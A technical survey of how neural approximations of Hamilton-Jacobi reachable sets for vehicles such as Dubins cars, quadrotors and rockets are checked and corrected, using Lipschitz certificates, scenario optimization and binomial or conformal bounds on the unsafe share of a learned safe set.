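# Lipschitz certification and scenario-based correction of neural reachable sets

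## Learned reachable tubes and why they need checking

Engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a technique from control theory, to work out from the equations of motion of a car, drone or aircraft which starting states still allow it to avoid a hazard, and how it should steer to do so. The result often goes into a safety filter, a program that overrides an ordinary controller only when the machine comes close to an unsafe state. Exact computation is practical only for systems with a handful of state variables. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate the answer, which introduces errors.

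A designer therefore has to decide what would justify trusting such a network's "safe" label. One group of methods derives worst-case bounds that hold for every state in a region. Another, starting from the same few definitions, simulates a large random sample of states and bounds the failure rate with a stated confidence.

### The value function and its equation

A system has a state x, a list of n numbers such as position, heading and speed, and a control u that a driver or program picks from an allowed range. The dynamics ẋ = f(x, u) give the rate at which the state changes. The hazard is a set of states called the target set. A margin function l(x) is positive outside the hazard and zero or negative inside it. This function is usually the signed distance to the hazard's edge.

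The Dubins car, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer, will serve as the running example. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading θ:

ṗ_x = v cos θ,  ṗ_y = v sin θ,  θ̇ = u

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) sets the speed v to 0.6 m/s, limits the turn rate u to 1.1 radians per second in either direction, and places a disc of radius 0.25 m at the origin as the obstacle. The margin is l(x) = √(p_x² + p_y²) − 0.25. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) uses the same speed and turn rate with a time horizon T of one second. At its maximum turn rate, this car follows a circle of radius 0.6/1.1, about 0.55 m, so it cannot avoid the disc by turning at the last moment.

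Each choice of control from a state x at time t produces a trajectory, whose smallest margin is its closest approach to the hazard. The value function V(x, t) is the best smallest margin that any control can achieve between t and T. The backward reachable tube (BRT) is the set of states with V(x, 0) ≤ 0, from which the system enters the hazard within the horizon no matter which control is chosen. The remaining states form the safe set.

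Suppose the car heads straight for the centre of the disc from a distance d. Its best option is to turn as sharply as it can to either side. The turning circle then gives V = √(d² + r²) − r − 0.25, with r ≈ 0.55, as long as the closest approach falls within the one-second horizon. From d = 0.65 m the car clears the disc by about 5 cm, so V ≈ 0.05. From d = 0.50 m the same turn cuts almost 6 cm into the disc, so V ≈ −0.06 and the state belongs to the BRT, even though the car starts 25 cm from the disc's edge.

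Few systems allow such a shortcut. In general V is the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality:

min{ D_t V(x, t) + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0,  with V(x, T) = l(x)

H(x, t) = max over u of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u)

Here D_t V is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state. The Hamiltonian H is the fastest rate at which any control can raise V by moving the state, so D_t V + H is the rate of change of V along a trajectory under the best control. This sum is zero while the closest approach is still ahead, because the worst future margin stays the same as the car moves towards that point. The difference l − V is the present margin minus the worst margin from now on. It cannot be negative, because the worst margin is taken over a period that includes the present, and it is zero when the closest approach is happening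 now. The outer minimum requires that neither expression is negative and that at least one is zero. Without the l − V term, a car that drove through the disc and came out before time T would count as safe. The condition V(x, T) = l(x) holds because only the present margin is left at the end of the horizon.

For the Dubins car the maximum over u has a closed form:

H = 0.6 (∂V/∂p_x · cos θ + ∂V/∂p_y · sin θ) + 1.1 |∂V/∂θ|

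The last term comes from turning at the maximum rate in whichever direction increases V. If an adversary such as wind or a pursuing aircraft acts on the system, the Hamiltonian also contains a minimum over the adversary's actions.

### From grids to networks

The standard solution method lays a grid over the state space and works backwards from the known values at time T. Lin and Bansal computed their reference solution for the Dubins car with 101 points per axis, or about a million points. At the same resolution, a five-dimensional grid has 10.5 billion points and needs 42 gigabytes to store one moment in time at four bytes per value. A six-dimensional grid needs more than four terabytes. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put the practical limit at five dimensions, and Jang and Xiao put it at six. A problem with three Dubins cars that have to avoid one another has nine dimensions.

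DeepReach, the solver that Bansal and Tomlin introduced, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a learned value Ṽ(x, t). Training needs no precomputed values of V, because the program can test Ṽ directly against the variational inequality. At each iteration it draws about 65,000 random states, computes the derivatives of Ṽ there, and inserts them into the left-hand side of the inequality to get the residual, which would be zero for the true V. Training adjusts the network to shrink the average size of the residual, together with a penalty for any mismatch between Ṽ and l at time T. The penalty is necessary because a constant function that lies below l everywhere also satisfies the variational inequality. The program first fits the final time alone and then moves the start time gradually back from T, so that correct values spread from the end of the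 horizon to earlier times.

Since the residual contains derivatives, the network must get slopes right as well as values. The widely used ReLU activation produces piecewise linear functions, whose slopes change abruptly. DeepReach uses sine activations, which have smooth derivatives. On Air3D, a pursuit problem with two vehicles and three state variables, Bansal and Tomlin found that ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks had mean squared errors an order of magnitude larger than sine networks.

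Later solvers have changed this method. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) writes the learned value as l(x) plus (T − t) times the network's output, so the final condition holds exactly, and adds approximate solutions from trajectory optimisation to the training data. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) moves to discrete time and reports benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions.

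A learned value function also defines a controller, called the induced policy, which at each moment applies the control that maximises ∇Ṽ · f(x, u). For the Dubins car, this means steering as sharply as possible to the left or right, depending on the sign of ∂Ṽ/∂θ.

### Why a small training loss is weak evidence

The training loss is an average, so it can be small even when the error is large in a small region. If the residual equals 1 on a thousandth of the domain and zero elsewhere, the mean is 0.001. Uniform sampling also rarely draws points from small regions. A box that spans a tenth of the range in each of nine coordinates fills one billionth of the space, so with batches of 65,000 samples, a point lands in it about once every 15,000 iterations.

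Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proved that DeepReach's approximation converges to the true solution uniformly, meaning at all points together, when the largest residual over the domain goes to zero. A vanishing average residual may not be enough. For avoidance problems without disturbances, Jang and Xiao proved that a function can meet the final condition, have zero residual at almost every point, and still differ from V, and that wherever it differs it overstates safety. The error comes from kinks, where the slope jumps and there is no derivative to test. Kinks fill no volume, so random samples miss them. A sine network is smooth, so the theorem describes a limit of training more than any finished network. But when Jang and Xiao trained their own architecture on the ordinary residual alone, it marked some unsafe states as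 safe, and 0.14% of simulated runs collided in its worst test setting. With a penalty on unsafe-side residuals only, both problems disappeared in those tests.

On Air3D, Bansal and Tomlin measured a mean squared error of 0.00019 and a misclassified volume of 0.43%, and they conceded that inevitable prediction errors make theoretical safety guarantees difficult. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) retrained a version of DeepReach on the same problem and found that it marked 0.2% of the truly unsafe states as safe. When they posed the same pursuit in six state variables, the share rose to 1.2%. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, and on the six-variable version the learned value was higher than the true value at about half of all states.

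Even a share of misclassified states this small matters when a controller depends on the BRT, because those states lie along its boundary and a safety filter lets the system run up to that boundary before it acts. Givens and colleagues started Air3D simulations from states that a grid solution had confirmed as safe, against a pursuer that always turned towards the evader. Collisions ended 17.8% of the runs without a filter and still ended 4.6% with the DeepReach filter.

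Some failures are much larger. Feng and colleagues report learned value functions far from the truth despite a low training loss. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained plain networks on the residual at uniformly drawn points, without DeepReach's sine activations or its gradual extension of the horizon. On a drone problem with only two state variables, the relative error averaged 0.35 over three random initialisations, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the result depended heavily on the starting weights. On a 40-dimensional problem, the learned safe set did not overlap with the states that the network's own policy kept safe. Their remedy, which draws training points along simulated trajectories, cut the relative error on that problem from 1.77 to 0.10. Better training helps, but a designer with a 40-dimensional system usually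 has no true solution to compare against and cannot tell from the loss whether the network is accurate.

### What a simulation proves

Simulation offers a check that does not depend on the residual. Start at x, let the induced policy steer until time T, and record the smallest margin along the way. This number is the rollout margin J(x). Lin and Bansal build their method on a simple inequality:

J(x) ≤ V(x, 0)

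V(x, 0) is the best smallest margin that any control can achieve from x. The induced policy produces one of those controls, so its smallest margin, J(x), cannot exceed V(x, 0). If J(x) is positive, V(x, 0) is positive too and the state is safe. A successful run proves this even if the network is badly wrong elsewhere, provided that the simulation is accurate and the model matches the machine.

A failed run proves much less, because it shows only that this policy fails from that state. The car that heads for the disc from 0.65 m away starts in a safe state, with V ≈ 0.05. If it drives straight on, though, it ends the second 5 cm from the centre, 20 cm inside the disc, and J = −0.20. A learned policy that switched rapidly between left and right lock would do about as badly. Jang and Xiao found an extreme case with a ten-dimensional quadrotor in a large room. All but 0.7% of the states that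 a DeepReach network marked safe had at least one collision-free control among the roughly one thousand they tried, yet the network's own policy crashed from 13% of them.

A checker that treats every failed run as evidence of an unsafe state will therefore discard some safe states, but it will never accept an unsafe state because of a successful run. This is often the right tradeoff, since the machine will fly with the learned policy, not the ideal one. The inequality holds only without disturbances. If there is an adversary, a run tests only one pattern of interference, and a worse one may exist.

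### From single states to whole sets

A run shows whether one state is safe, but the safe set contains infinitely many states. Extending the result to nearby states requires a limit on how fast the outcome can change as the state changes. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y. The distance to the disc has L = 1, so moving the car by 10 cm changes that distance by at most 10 cm.

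The worst-case strategy uses such constants. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) first learn a value function, then use the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to bound how far trajectories from nearby states can drift apart, so that one simulated trajectory can certify a whole neighbourhood. Their certificate is deterministic and covers every state in the certified set and every disturbance within the assumed bounds. A related approach, without using trajectories, proves a bound on the residual over an entire region, which implies a bound on the error of Ṽ. Both approaches need reliable constants or proofs about the dynamics or the network.

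The sampling strategy requires less knowledge of the system but gives a weaker guarantee. Lin and Bansal draw random states from the whole state space, simulate each one, and set the threshold for "safe" at the highest learned value among the states that failed. They then sample again above that threshold, and repeat until a fresh sample shows no failures. The final threshold, the correction level δ, replaces zero. If the network was too cautious, δ can lie below zero, which enlarges the safe set. With high confidence, at most a small share of the corrected set is unsafe. In a follow-up, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lin and Bansal accept a few failures in the sample, because they regard outlier errors as inevitable in a learned tube, and they weaken the guarantee accordingly. In both versions, the network can be a black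 box as long as someone can simulate its policy.

The papers use different notation. Below, a positive value always means safe, and V = 0 counts as unsafe. Li and colleagues, who study how to reach a goal without a crash, also use positive values for success. Bansal and Tomlin use negative values for success when the target is a goal, so their inequalities have to be flipped. As in Lin and Bansal, ε is the largest share of the set that may be unsafe. Givens and colleagues use ε for a safety margin on the residual, and Li and colleagues use it, with subscripts, for the limits on control and disturbance. Other certification papers use ε for the radius of a certified neighbourhood, here ρ, or for a proved bound on the value error, here e. Givens and colleagues call an unsafe state marked safe a false negative, while Feng and colleagues call it a false positive.

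## Raising the safety threshold until sampled violations stop

A learned value function that marks some unsafe states as safe can still be useful if the values it assigns to those states have an upper bound. For example, if the learned policy fails only from states with a learned value of at most 0.1, a designer can avoid relying on a mistaken label by treating only states above 0.1 as safe. Lin and Bansal's original method is based on this idea and uses random simulation to find the bound.

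### The correction level

They define the correction level δ as the highest learned value of any state whose rollout fails:

δ = max { Ṽ(x, 0) : J(x) ≤ 0 }

Every state with a learned value above δ is safe. To prove this, take any unsafe state x, which has V(x, 0) ≤ 0. The rollout margin J never exceeds V, so J(x) ≤ 0 as well. The maximum is therefore taken over a set that includes x, so the learned value of x is at most δ. The proof also applies to a value function from a grid solver.

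If no rollout fails anywhere, Lin and Bansal set δ to −∞ and the whole state space counts as safe.

The method depends only on how the network ranks states. Subtracting 0.2 from every learned value lowers δ by 0.2 and leaves the corrected set unchanged. Even when the values are badly wrong, the correction removes no successful states as long as the network ranks every failing state below every successful one. But a poor policy can raise δ even where the learned value is right. The car heading for the disc from 0.65 m away has a true value of about 0.05. If the network gives that value but has the wrong slope there, the policy may steer badly and hit the disc, and δ is then at least 0.05.

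Computing δ exactly means searching the whole state space for the failing state with the highest learned value. Ṽ and J are generally non-convex functions of the state, so a hill-climbing search can stop at a local peak. J also has no formula, so each evaluation takes a full simulation. Because the induced policy switches between full left and full right lock, a tiny change in the starting state can change the outcome abruptly.

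An incomplete search can also make the safe set too large. It returns the highest failing value it has found, which is below the true δ if the search missed a higher one. Random sampling has the same weakness. Lin and Bansal's theorem bounds the unsafe share of the set above the sampled level, not δ itself, although they speak of a high-confidence bound on δ.

### The sampling loop

The loop starts with the level at −∞, so the first batch of N random states comes from the whole state space. The highest learned value among its failures becomes the new level, and each later batch of N states comes only from the region above the current level. To get such a batch, the program draws states from the whole space and discards those whose learned value is too low. Checking a state takes little compute because it requires one network evaluation and no simulation. The loop stops when a batch contains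 no failures or after a preset number of rounds, M.

In Lin and Bansal's poster for the work, the first batch of samples comes from outside the trained BRT, which amounts to starting the level at zero, so it could only rise. Starting at −∞ lets the level settle below zero and recover safe states that a conservative network had classified as unsafe.

Lin and Bansal found that the loop ended within three or four rounds. A ranking argument explains this. The second round finds a failure only if the highest failing value in its batch exceeds the highest in the first batch. If all batches came from the same distribution, this would happen half the time. The third round would also find a failure only if the highest failing values of the three batches were in increasing order, which has probability 1/6. For the fourth round the probability is 1/24, and the average number of rounds is e, or about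 2.7. Later batches concentrate the same number of states in a smaller region, so they find failures somewhat more often. If the region above the level fills half the state space, the average is about 3.0.

Lin and Bansal expect the loop to finish sooner when the value function is more accurate. By the ranking argument, accuracy affects how soon the loop finishes only by changing the share of the state space that lies above the level, so a quick finish is weak evidence of a good network.

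### How many samples the theorem requires

The sample size comes from scenario optimization, a technique for problems with infinitely many constraints. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, consider a problem with d decision variables in which every constraint is convex in those variables. They keep only N randomly chosen constraints and solve the reduced problem. If

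N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, the solution violates at most a share ε of all the constraints, including those that nobody sampled.

Finding δ fits this form with a single decision variable g, which we minimise subject to Ṽ(x, 0) ≤ g for every failing state x. Each failing state rules out every g below its learned value, while successful states add no constraint. In both cases the remaining values of g form a convex set. The theorem needs convexity only in g, so the irregular shapes of Ṽ and J, which make exact optimisation hard, don't matter here.

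With d = 1, Lin and Bansal's theorem requires

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

If the loop ends with a batch of this size that has no violations, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the corrected safe set is unsafe. This fraction is measured under the program's sampling distribution, which here is uniform over the set. Lin and Bansal choose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, so N is 2000 × (ln(10¹⁶) + 1), which rounds up to 75,683 states per round.

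Higher confidence requires relatively few extra states, because the batch size grows with the logarithm of 1/β. Moving from β = 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁶ adds about 18,400 states to a batch, while reducing ε tenfold makes the batch ten times larger.

### Whether the guarantee survives adaptive stopping

Campi and colleagues' theorem applies to a solution computed from one batch of samples, drawn from a distribution chosen in advance. In the loop, the last batch's distribution depends on the earlier batches. The final level also comes from those earlier batches, and the last batch only tests it.

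Lin and Bansal apply the theorem only to the last batch, arguing that the program draws it independently from the set above the returned level and does not change the level afterwards. But this batch is the last one only because it contained no failures. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in groups of ten and stops after the first group that is all heads. The final group always shows ten heads, which is no evidence that the coin is biased. In the same way, a loop that tests one bad set after another could eventually stop on a batch that contains no failures by chance.

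In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) use the same loop in a drone-racing simulation to shrink a ball of starting states until no sampled state in it fails. They treat the earlier rounds as constructing the ball and the last round as verifying it once fixed, and leave certification of the whole procedure to future work.

A union bound limits the total chance of error by adding up the chances of an error in each round. Given the results of all earlier rounds, the level in the current round is a known number, and the set above it is fixed. Call this set bad if the learned policy fails from more than a share ε of it. Each fresh state then misses the failing part with probability below 1 − ε, so a batch of N fresh states misses it with probability below (1 − ε)^N. This bound holds for every possible history, so it also holds on average over all histories. *Data-Driven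 Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) uses the same averaging step, known as the tower property, for sets fitted to earlier data.

The loop returns a bad set only if a bad set passes its test in some round. With at most M rounds,

P(the loop returns a bad set) ≤ M(1 − ε)^N

For ε = 10⁻³ and N = 75,683, one round contributes about 10⁻³³, so the total would stay below β = 10⁻¹⁶ even after 10¹⁶ rounds. Lin and Bansal's conclusion therefore holds by a wide margin, although their proof omits this step. The argument also covers the loop in Smith and colleagues' work, which uses batches of 158 states with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. For that loop, the bound holds for up to about 17,000 rounds per run.

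Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, had already proved a general result of this kind for any procedure that proposes a design, tests it on fresh samples and then revises it. Their version needs no limit on the number of rounds. Round k may use up a share 6/(π²k²) of β, and these shares add up to one over infinitely many rounds. When the test allows no failures, the batch in round k needs

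N_k = (1/ε) ln(π²k²/(6β))

states. With Lin and Bansal's ε and β, this comes to 37,340 states in the first round and 40,112 in the fourth. Four rounds take about 156,000 simulations in total, compared with about 303,000 at 75,683 per round.

If a designer fixed one set in advance and tested it once, the only requirement would be (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which 36,823 states satisfy. Campi and colleagues derive their formula from a tighter condition, which reduces to this same inequality for d = 1. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, also notes that the formula with the factor 2 may be conservative. The larger figure of 75,683 therefore comes from using a simpler formula for convenience. Allowing four rounds of adaptive stopping raises the requirement only slightly, from 36,823 to 38,209 states per batch.

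The guarantee depends only on the clean batch at the end, so the earlier rounds can use any search that finds failures efficiently, including small batches or a deliberate search for bad states. Calafiore analyses a related scheme that alternates between designing with few samples and testing with many. On a control problem with 11 decision variables, a design based on 10,440 samples took 2,790 seconds. The alternating scheme used 2,000 samples for each design and 63,000 for each test, and took 224 seconds on average. It was faster because checking a finished design takes much less time than optimising over thousands of constraints. In Lin and Bansal's loop, every sampled state requires one simulation whether it is used for design or testing, so alternating would save less time.

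Dietrich and colleagues found a similar advantage when they used 3,000 simulated outcomes to estimate the states that a six-dimensional quadrotor can reach. Fitting the set to 1,000 outcomes and testing it on the other 2,000 gave ε = 0.019 in under a minute. A scenario method that used all 3,000 for fitting gave ε = 0.051 and took about 5.5 hours. The search still needs a reasonable share of the data. With only 10 outcomes for fitting, the set was so poor that ε rose to 0.765.

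The loop can also reach its limit of M rounds while failures still occur. Lin and Bansal leave the guarantee for this case to future work, but the scenario theorem gives a weaker one. Because the last batch determined the final level, as the theorem requires, failing states above that level make up at most a share ε of the region from which the batch was drawn. If only a fraction p of this region lies above the final level, the failing share of the remaining set can be as large as ε/p.

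### Results for cars and a rocket

Lin and Bansal first tried the method on a Dubins car network that they had deliberately undertrained, stopping after 8,000 epochs instead of the 100,000 used in the original DeepReach work. At some headings the learned BRT was smaller than the true one, so the network marked unsafe states as safe. The loop ended after four rounds at a level of 0.3728. In the heading slices they compared with a grid solution, the corrected BRT covered all the truly unsafe states. They then simulated one million new states from the corrected safe set, and three failed.

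The learned value estimates clearance in metres, so a level of 0.3728 rejects every state with a predicted clearance of about 37 cm or less, which is more than the disc's 25 cm radius. With a one-second horizon and a level of zero, an accurate value function would accept a car driving straight at the disc from about 0.58 m away. At a level of 0.3728, the car has to start more than 1.03 m away.

The second network trained for the full 100,000 epochs and treated headings of −π and π as the same direction. Its level was −0.0016. Its safe set had been slightly too small, and the correction enlarged it by an amount that rounds to 0%. In a million new states, the failure rate was 32 per million, about ten times the undertrained network's rate, probably because the accurate network's safe set extends up to the true boundary.

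Lin and Bansal also trained a network for a Dubins car that has to reach the disc instead of avoiding it, so the BRT contains the states from which the car succeeds. The learned BRT extended slightly beyond the true one, and the correction removed 10% of the learned BRT.

For the other two problems, Lin and Bansal had no grid solution to compare with. One was the nine-dimensional problem with three Dubins cars, which must stay at least 0.25 m apart. The learned safe set contained states that led to collisions, and the correction removed 26% of its volume. Of a million new states from the corrected set, five failed. The other problem involved a rocket with six state variables that must reach a landing zone. Its corrected set had the same failure rate.

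All four measured failure rates are far below the permitted 1,000 per million, which the ranking argument also explains. A new random state has at most a one in N + 1 chance of failing with a higher learned value than every failure in a batch of N. The share of states that fail and have learned values above the level should therefore be on the order of 1/N, or 13 per million, and the measured rates range from 3 to 32. The stated ε is much larger because it has to hold for all but one in 10¹⁶ possible samples. With the sharper count, the same four-round run supports ε ≈ 0.0005 at β = 10⁻¹⁶ and ε ≈ 0.00008 at β = 0.01.

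Lin and Bansal may well be right that learned value functions are less accurate in higher dimensions, but the 26% loss they take as a sign of this is weak evidence. The loss depends on the single worst failure in the sample, and it includes safe states that rank below that failure.

δ has also been suggested as a way to compare the quality of networks when no true solution is available. This can mislead, because a constant shift in the learned values changes δ without changing the corrected set. Comparing the volumes of the corrected sets at the same ε and β would be fairer.

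### One threshold for every state

The undertrained Dubins network failed mostly near a heading of π. The correction also greatly enlarged the BRT at other headings, where the network was almost accurate, because a single level applies to the entire state space. One failing state with a learned value of 0.37 removes every state with a lower learned value from the safe set, even distant states where the network is accurate.

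Simulating a larger batch tends to raise the level and shrink the set, because the batch is more likely to contain a rare failure with a high learned value. In return, the designer gets a smaller ε. Lin and Bansal concede in their follow-up that the original method is highly sensitive to outliers, because it can only certify a set that contains no sampled failures.

Dividing the state space into regions and running the loop separately in each can reduce the loss of safe volume, because only regions with large errors get a high level. Choosing the regions by hand is difficult, especially in many dimensions. Lin and Bansal therefore trained a second, simpler network on one million simulated examples to predict a state's rollout margin. They sorted states into ten bins by predicted margin and corrected each bin separately. The BRT then fitted the true one much more closely at the headings where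 the first network was accurate, and the volume of the safe set grew by 35%.

The guarantee does not depend on the second network's accuracy, because the network only assigns states to bins and the loop then tests each bin with fresh simulations. Poor predictions would mix good and bad regions, reducing the volume gained. If at most a share ε of each bin's safe set is unsafe, the same is true of all ten together. Using ten bins multiplies the chance of a false guarantee by ten, which hardly matters when that chance is around 10⁻³².

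The number of simulations is a more serious drawback. If each bin uses 75,683 states per round and needs three or four rounds, the ten corrections take between two and three million simulations, compared with about 300,000 for the uniform correction. The second network also needs a million examples of its own and took an hour to train, while the first trained for less than half an hour. At the same speed, the full 100,000 epochs would take about six hours, and for the Dubins car full training made the correction almost unnecessary. Binning is therefore more attractive when further training no longer helps.

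Lin and Bansal tried binning only on the undertrained Dubins network, where the errors were close together. Binning would help less with isolated failures scattered across the state space. The loop ends only when a batch contains no failures, so a single outlier in each bin would be enough to raise all ten levels.

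## Accepting a few violations and counting them

A loop that stops only after a batch without failures works badly on a network with scattered errors. Suppose the learned policy fails from one state in 10,000, and these states are as common at high learned values as at low ones. A batch of 75,683 states then contains seven or eight failures on average, and only about one batch in 2,000 has none. Each round raises the level to the highest failing value and discards most of the remaining set. The smaller set has the same failure rate, so the next batch contains about as many failures and the set keeps shrinking towards nothing, even though 99.99% of the original set was safe.

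In their follow-up, Lin and Bansal keep the set, count the failures and report a weaker guarantee.

### The bound for k failures

Fix a set S, usually all states whose learned value exceeds some chosen level. Draw N independent states from S, simulate each one under the learned policy, and let k be the number of runs with J ≤ 0. Lin and Bansal prove that if ε satisfies

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^{N−i} ≤ β

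then, with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of S is unsafe. Here C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the policy failed from exactly a share ε of S. For k = 0 it becomes (1−ε)^N ≤ β, the condition for testing one fixed set without failures.

Lin and Bansal derive the bound from scenario optimization, but for a fixed set it follows from the binomial distribution. Let p be the true share of S from which the policy fails, so that the number of failures in N trials is binomial with probability p. For each possible count k, let ε(k) be the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability β. A higher failure probability makes k or fewer failures less likely, so the reported bound ε(k) is below p only if the probability of k or fewer failures, computed with p, is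 below β. The probability of observing any such k is less than β, because it is at most the probability of observing the largest such k or fewer failures. The unsafe share of S cannot exceed p, since every unsafe state produces a failed run.

For a set fixed in advance, a batch of 75,683 states with up to 16 failures still supports the zero-failure loop's guarantee of ε = 0.001 at β = 10⁻¹⁶. In the example with scattered errors, a batch with eight failures would certify the whole original set at ε ≈ 0.0008.

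### What a slightly weaker guarantee buys

Lin and Bansal tested the bound on the nine-dimensional problem with three Dubins cars. They simulated 3,684,118 states in one set and found 731 failures, a rate of 0.0198%. At 90% confidence (β = 0.1), the bound gives ε ≈ 0.00021, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, the same count gives ε ≈ 0.000265, or about 99.973%. The sample size is the smallest N for which a batch without failures would certify ε = 10⁻⁵ at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

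The zero-failure method assures 99.999% safety on this problem, but only for a safe set that covers 0.56 of the state space by volume. Lowering the assured safety to 99.974% raises that share to 0.81, a 45% increase.

The permitted unsafe share rises 26-fold in return. The new failures are probably mostly in the added region, because the smaller set had passed a test with no failures. If they are all there, up to one state in 1,200 in that region may be unsafe, about three times the average for the whole set. A machine that spends most of its time in the added region would therefore face a higher risk than that average.

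Running more simulations can enlarge the certified set here, because a larger batch brings ε closer to the observed failure rate, whereas in the zero-failure loop it tends to shrink the set. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, 20 failures in 100,000 runs give ε ≈ 0.00083, four times the observed rate. With 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, the observed rate is nearly the same, but the bound is only a third above it. The largest set that meets a given target therefore grows with N, up to the set whose true failure rate equals the target. Lin and Bansal observed this levelling off for a target of 99.968%.

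### The conformal route to the same bound

In split conformal prediction, the formula comes from ranking. Each held-out sample gets a score, and a new sample's score is equally likely to fall into any of the N + 1 gaps between the sorted scores. Lin and Bansal use −J as the score, so the worst runs score highest.

Suppose the designer decides beforehand to use the (k+1)-th smallest rollout margin as a cutoff. If no two margins tie, replacing each margin with the fraction of S that has a lower one gives N random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The (k+1)-th smallest follows a Beta(k+1, N−k) distribution, so the share of S with margins above the cutoff follows a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution, with mean (N−k)/(N+1). If exactly k runs failed, the cutoff is the smallest positive margin, and every state with a margin above it is safe.

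For k = 731 and N = 3,684,118, the Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution has a mean of 99.980% and a tenth percentile of 99.979%. The tenth percentile matches the figure quoted above exactly, because the probability that a variable with this distribution falls below 1 − ε equals the binomial sum.

Three later papers object to one step in this argument. The distribution holds for a k chosen in advance, but Lin and Bansal set the conformal error rate to (k+1)/(N+1) after counting the failures. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, 2025) point out that the scenario theorem with discarded samples also requires k to be chosen in advance. Coppola and Mazo (*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, 2025) conclude that the conformal argument gives no valid safety guarantee.

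They illustrate this with two samples. A conformal rule predicts "safe" for the next state unless both sampled states failed, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe" and cannot be wrong. The conformal theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 25%, the rule will be right for at least half of all new states. If the true failure rate is 60%, the rule reaches that accuracy only when both samples fail, which happens 36% of the time, and its prediction is then useless. When just one sample fails, the rule predicts "safe" and is right for only 40% of states. The theorem concerns how often the rule performs well, so it does not imply that at most half of all states fail.

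The objection invalidates the argument, but the value of ε is still correct. Coppola and Mazo recommend standard confidence intervals for a proportion, such as the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its one-sided upper limit is exactly the ε in Lin and Bansal's formula, and the binomial proof above allows k to be random. However, the Beta curve can't be read as the distribution of the safe share after the count is known, because the safe share of a fixed set is a fixed number, even though the designer doesn't know it.

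*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) repairs the conformal argument by dividing β by N + 1, so that it holds for every possible k at once. In the example with 731 failures, this would lower the assured share at 90% confidence from 99.979% to 99.976%. In the paper's test on a chaotic oscillator with 1,500 samples, the repaired bound averaged 0.0280, against 0.0226 for the direct binomial bound. With 15,000 samples, the averages were 0.0084 and 0.0073. The repair is valid, but a designer who only wants to know how often a fixed set fails has no reason to use it.

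### What the equivalence with scenario optimization covers

Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction in general reduces to scenario optimization, and they describe their proof as the first to show a strong relationship between the two fields. The reduction discards the k highest sampled scores, then minimises a single variable g subject to the constraint that no remaining score exceeds it. The solution is the highest remaining score, which is also the conformal cutoff. Campi and Garatti's 2011 theorem on "sampling and discarding" then bounds the share of new scores above g by the same binomial sum.

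The equivalence therefore covers the choice of one cutoff on one score, with k fixed beforehand. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same single-variable program. For a scenario program with d variables, the sum in the theorem runs from index 0 to k + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(k+d−1, k). This factor is 1 when d = 1, but 268,278 when d = 3 and k = 731 samples are discarded. The theorem also requires the final solution to violate every discarded constraint (*On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, 2020). Discarding the highest scores automatically meets this condition, but other ways of discarding may not.

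O'Sullivan and colleagues, who regard their work as the first formal connection, proved the result for a fixed number of discards and found that the Beta distribution is then exact. They also worked in the opposite direction, from conformal prediction to scenario programs with several variables, but recovered only a bound of d/(N+1) on the average violation. This bound applies to convex programs in which exactly d samples determine the solution and none are discarded.

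The two methods can still produce different sets in practice, because users often ask for different guarantees. Dietrich and colleagues ran both on the oscillator with a 5% error target. The sets were nearly identical with 72,347 samples, but with 1,047 samples the conformal rule reduced the set's volume by 3.2 units and the scenario rule by only 0.2. The scenario rule discarded six samples, since it had to meet the target with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The conformal rule could discard about 50, because its target was 95% coverage on average and the actual coverage could deviate by five percentage points.

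### Choosing the threshold after seeing the failures

The binomial proof assumes that S is fixed before the N states are drawn. But a designer will want to compute ε for many thresholds, then pick the largest set that meets the target or choose a tradeoff after seeing the whole curve. Lin and Bansal propose using the bound for this kind of search. Each candidate is another chance for a bad set to pass by luck, as is each round of the zero-failure loop.

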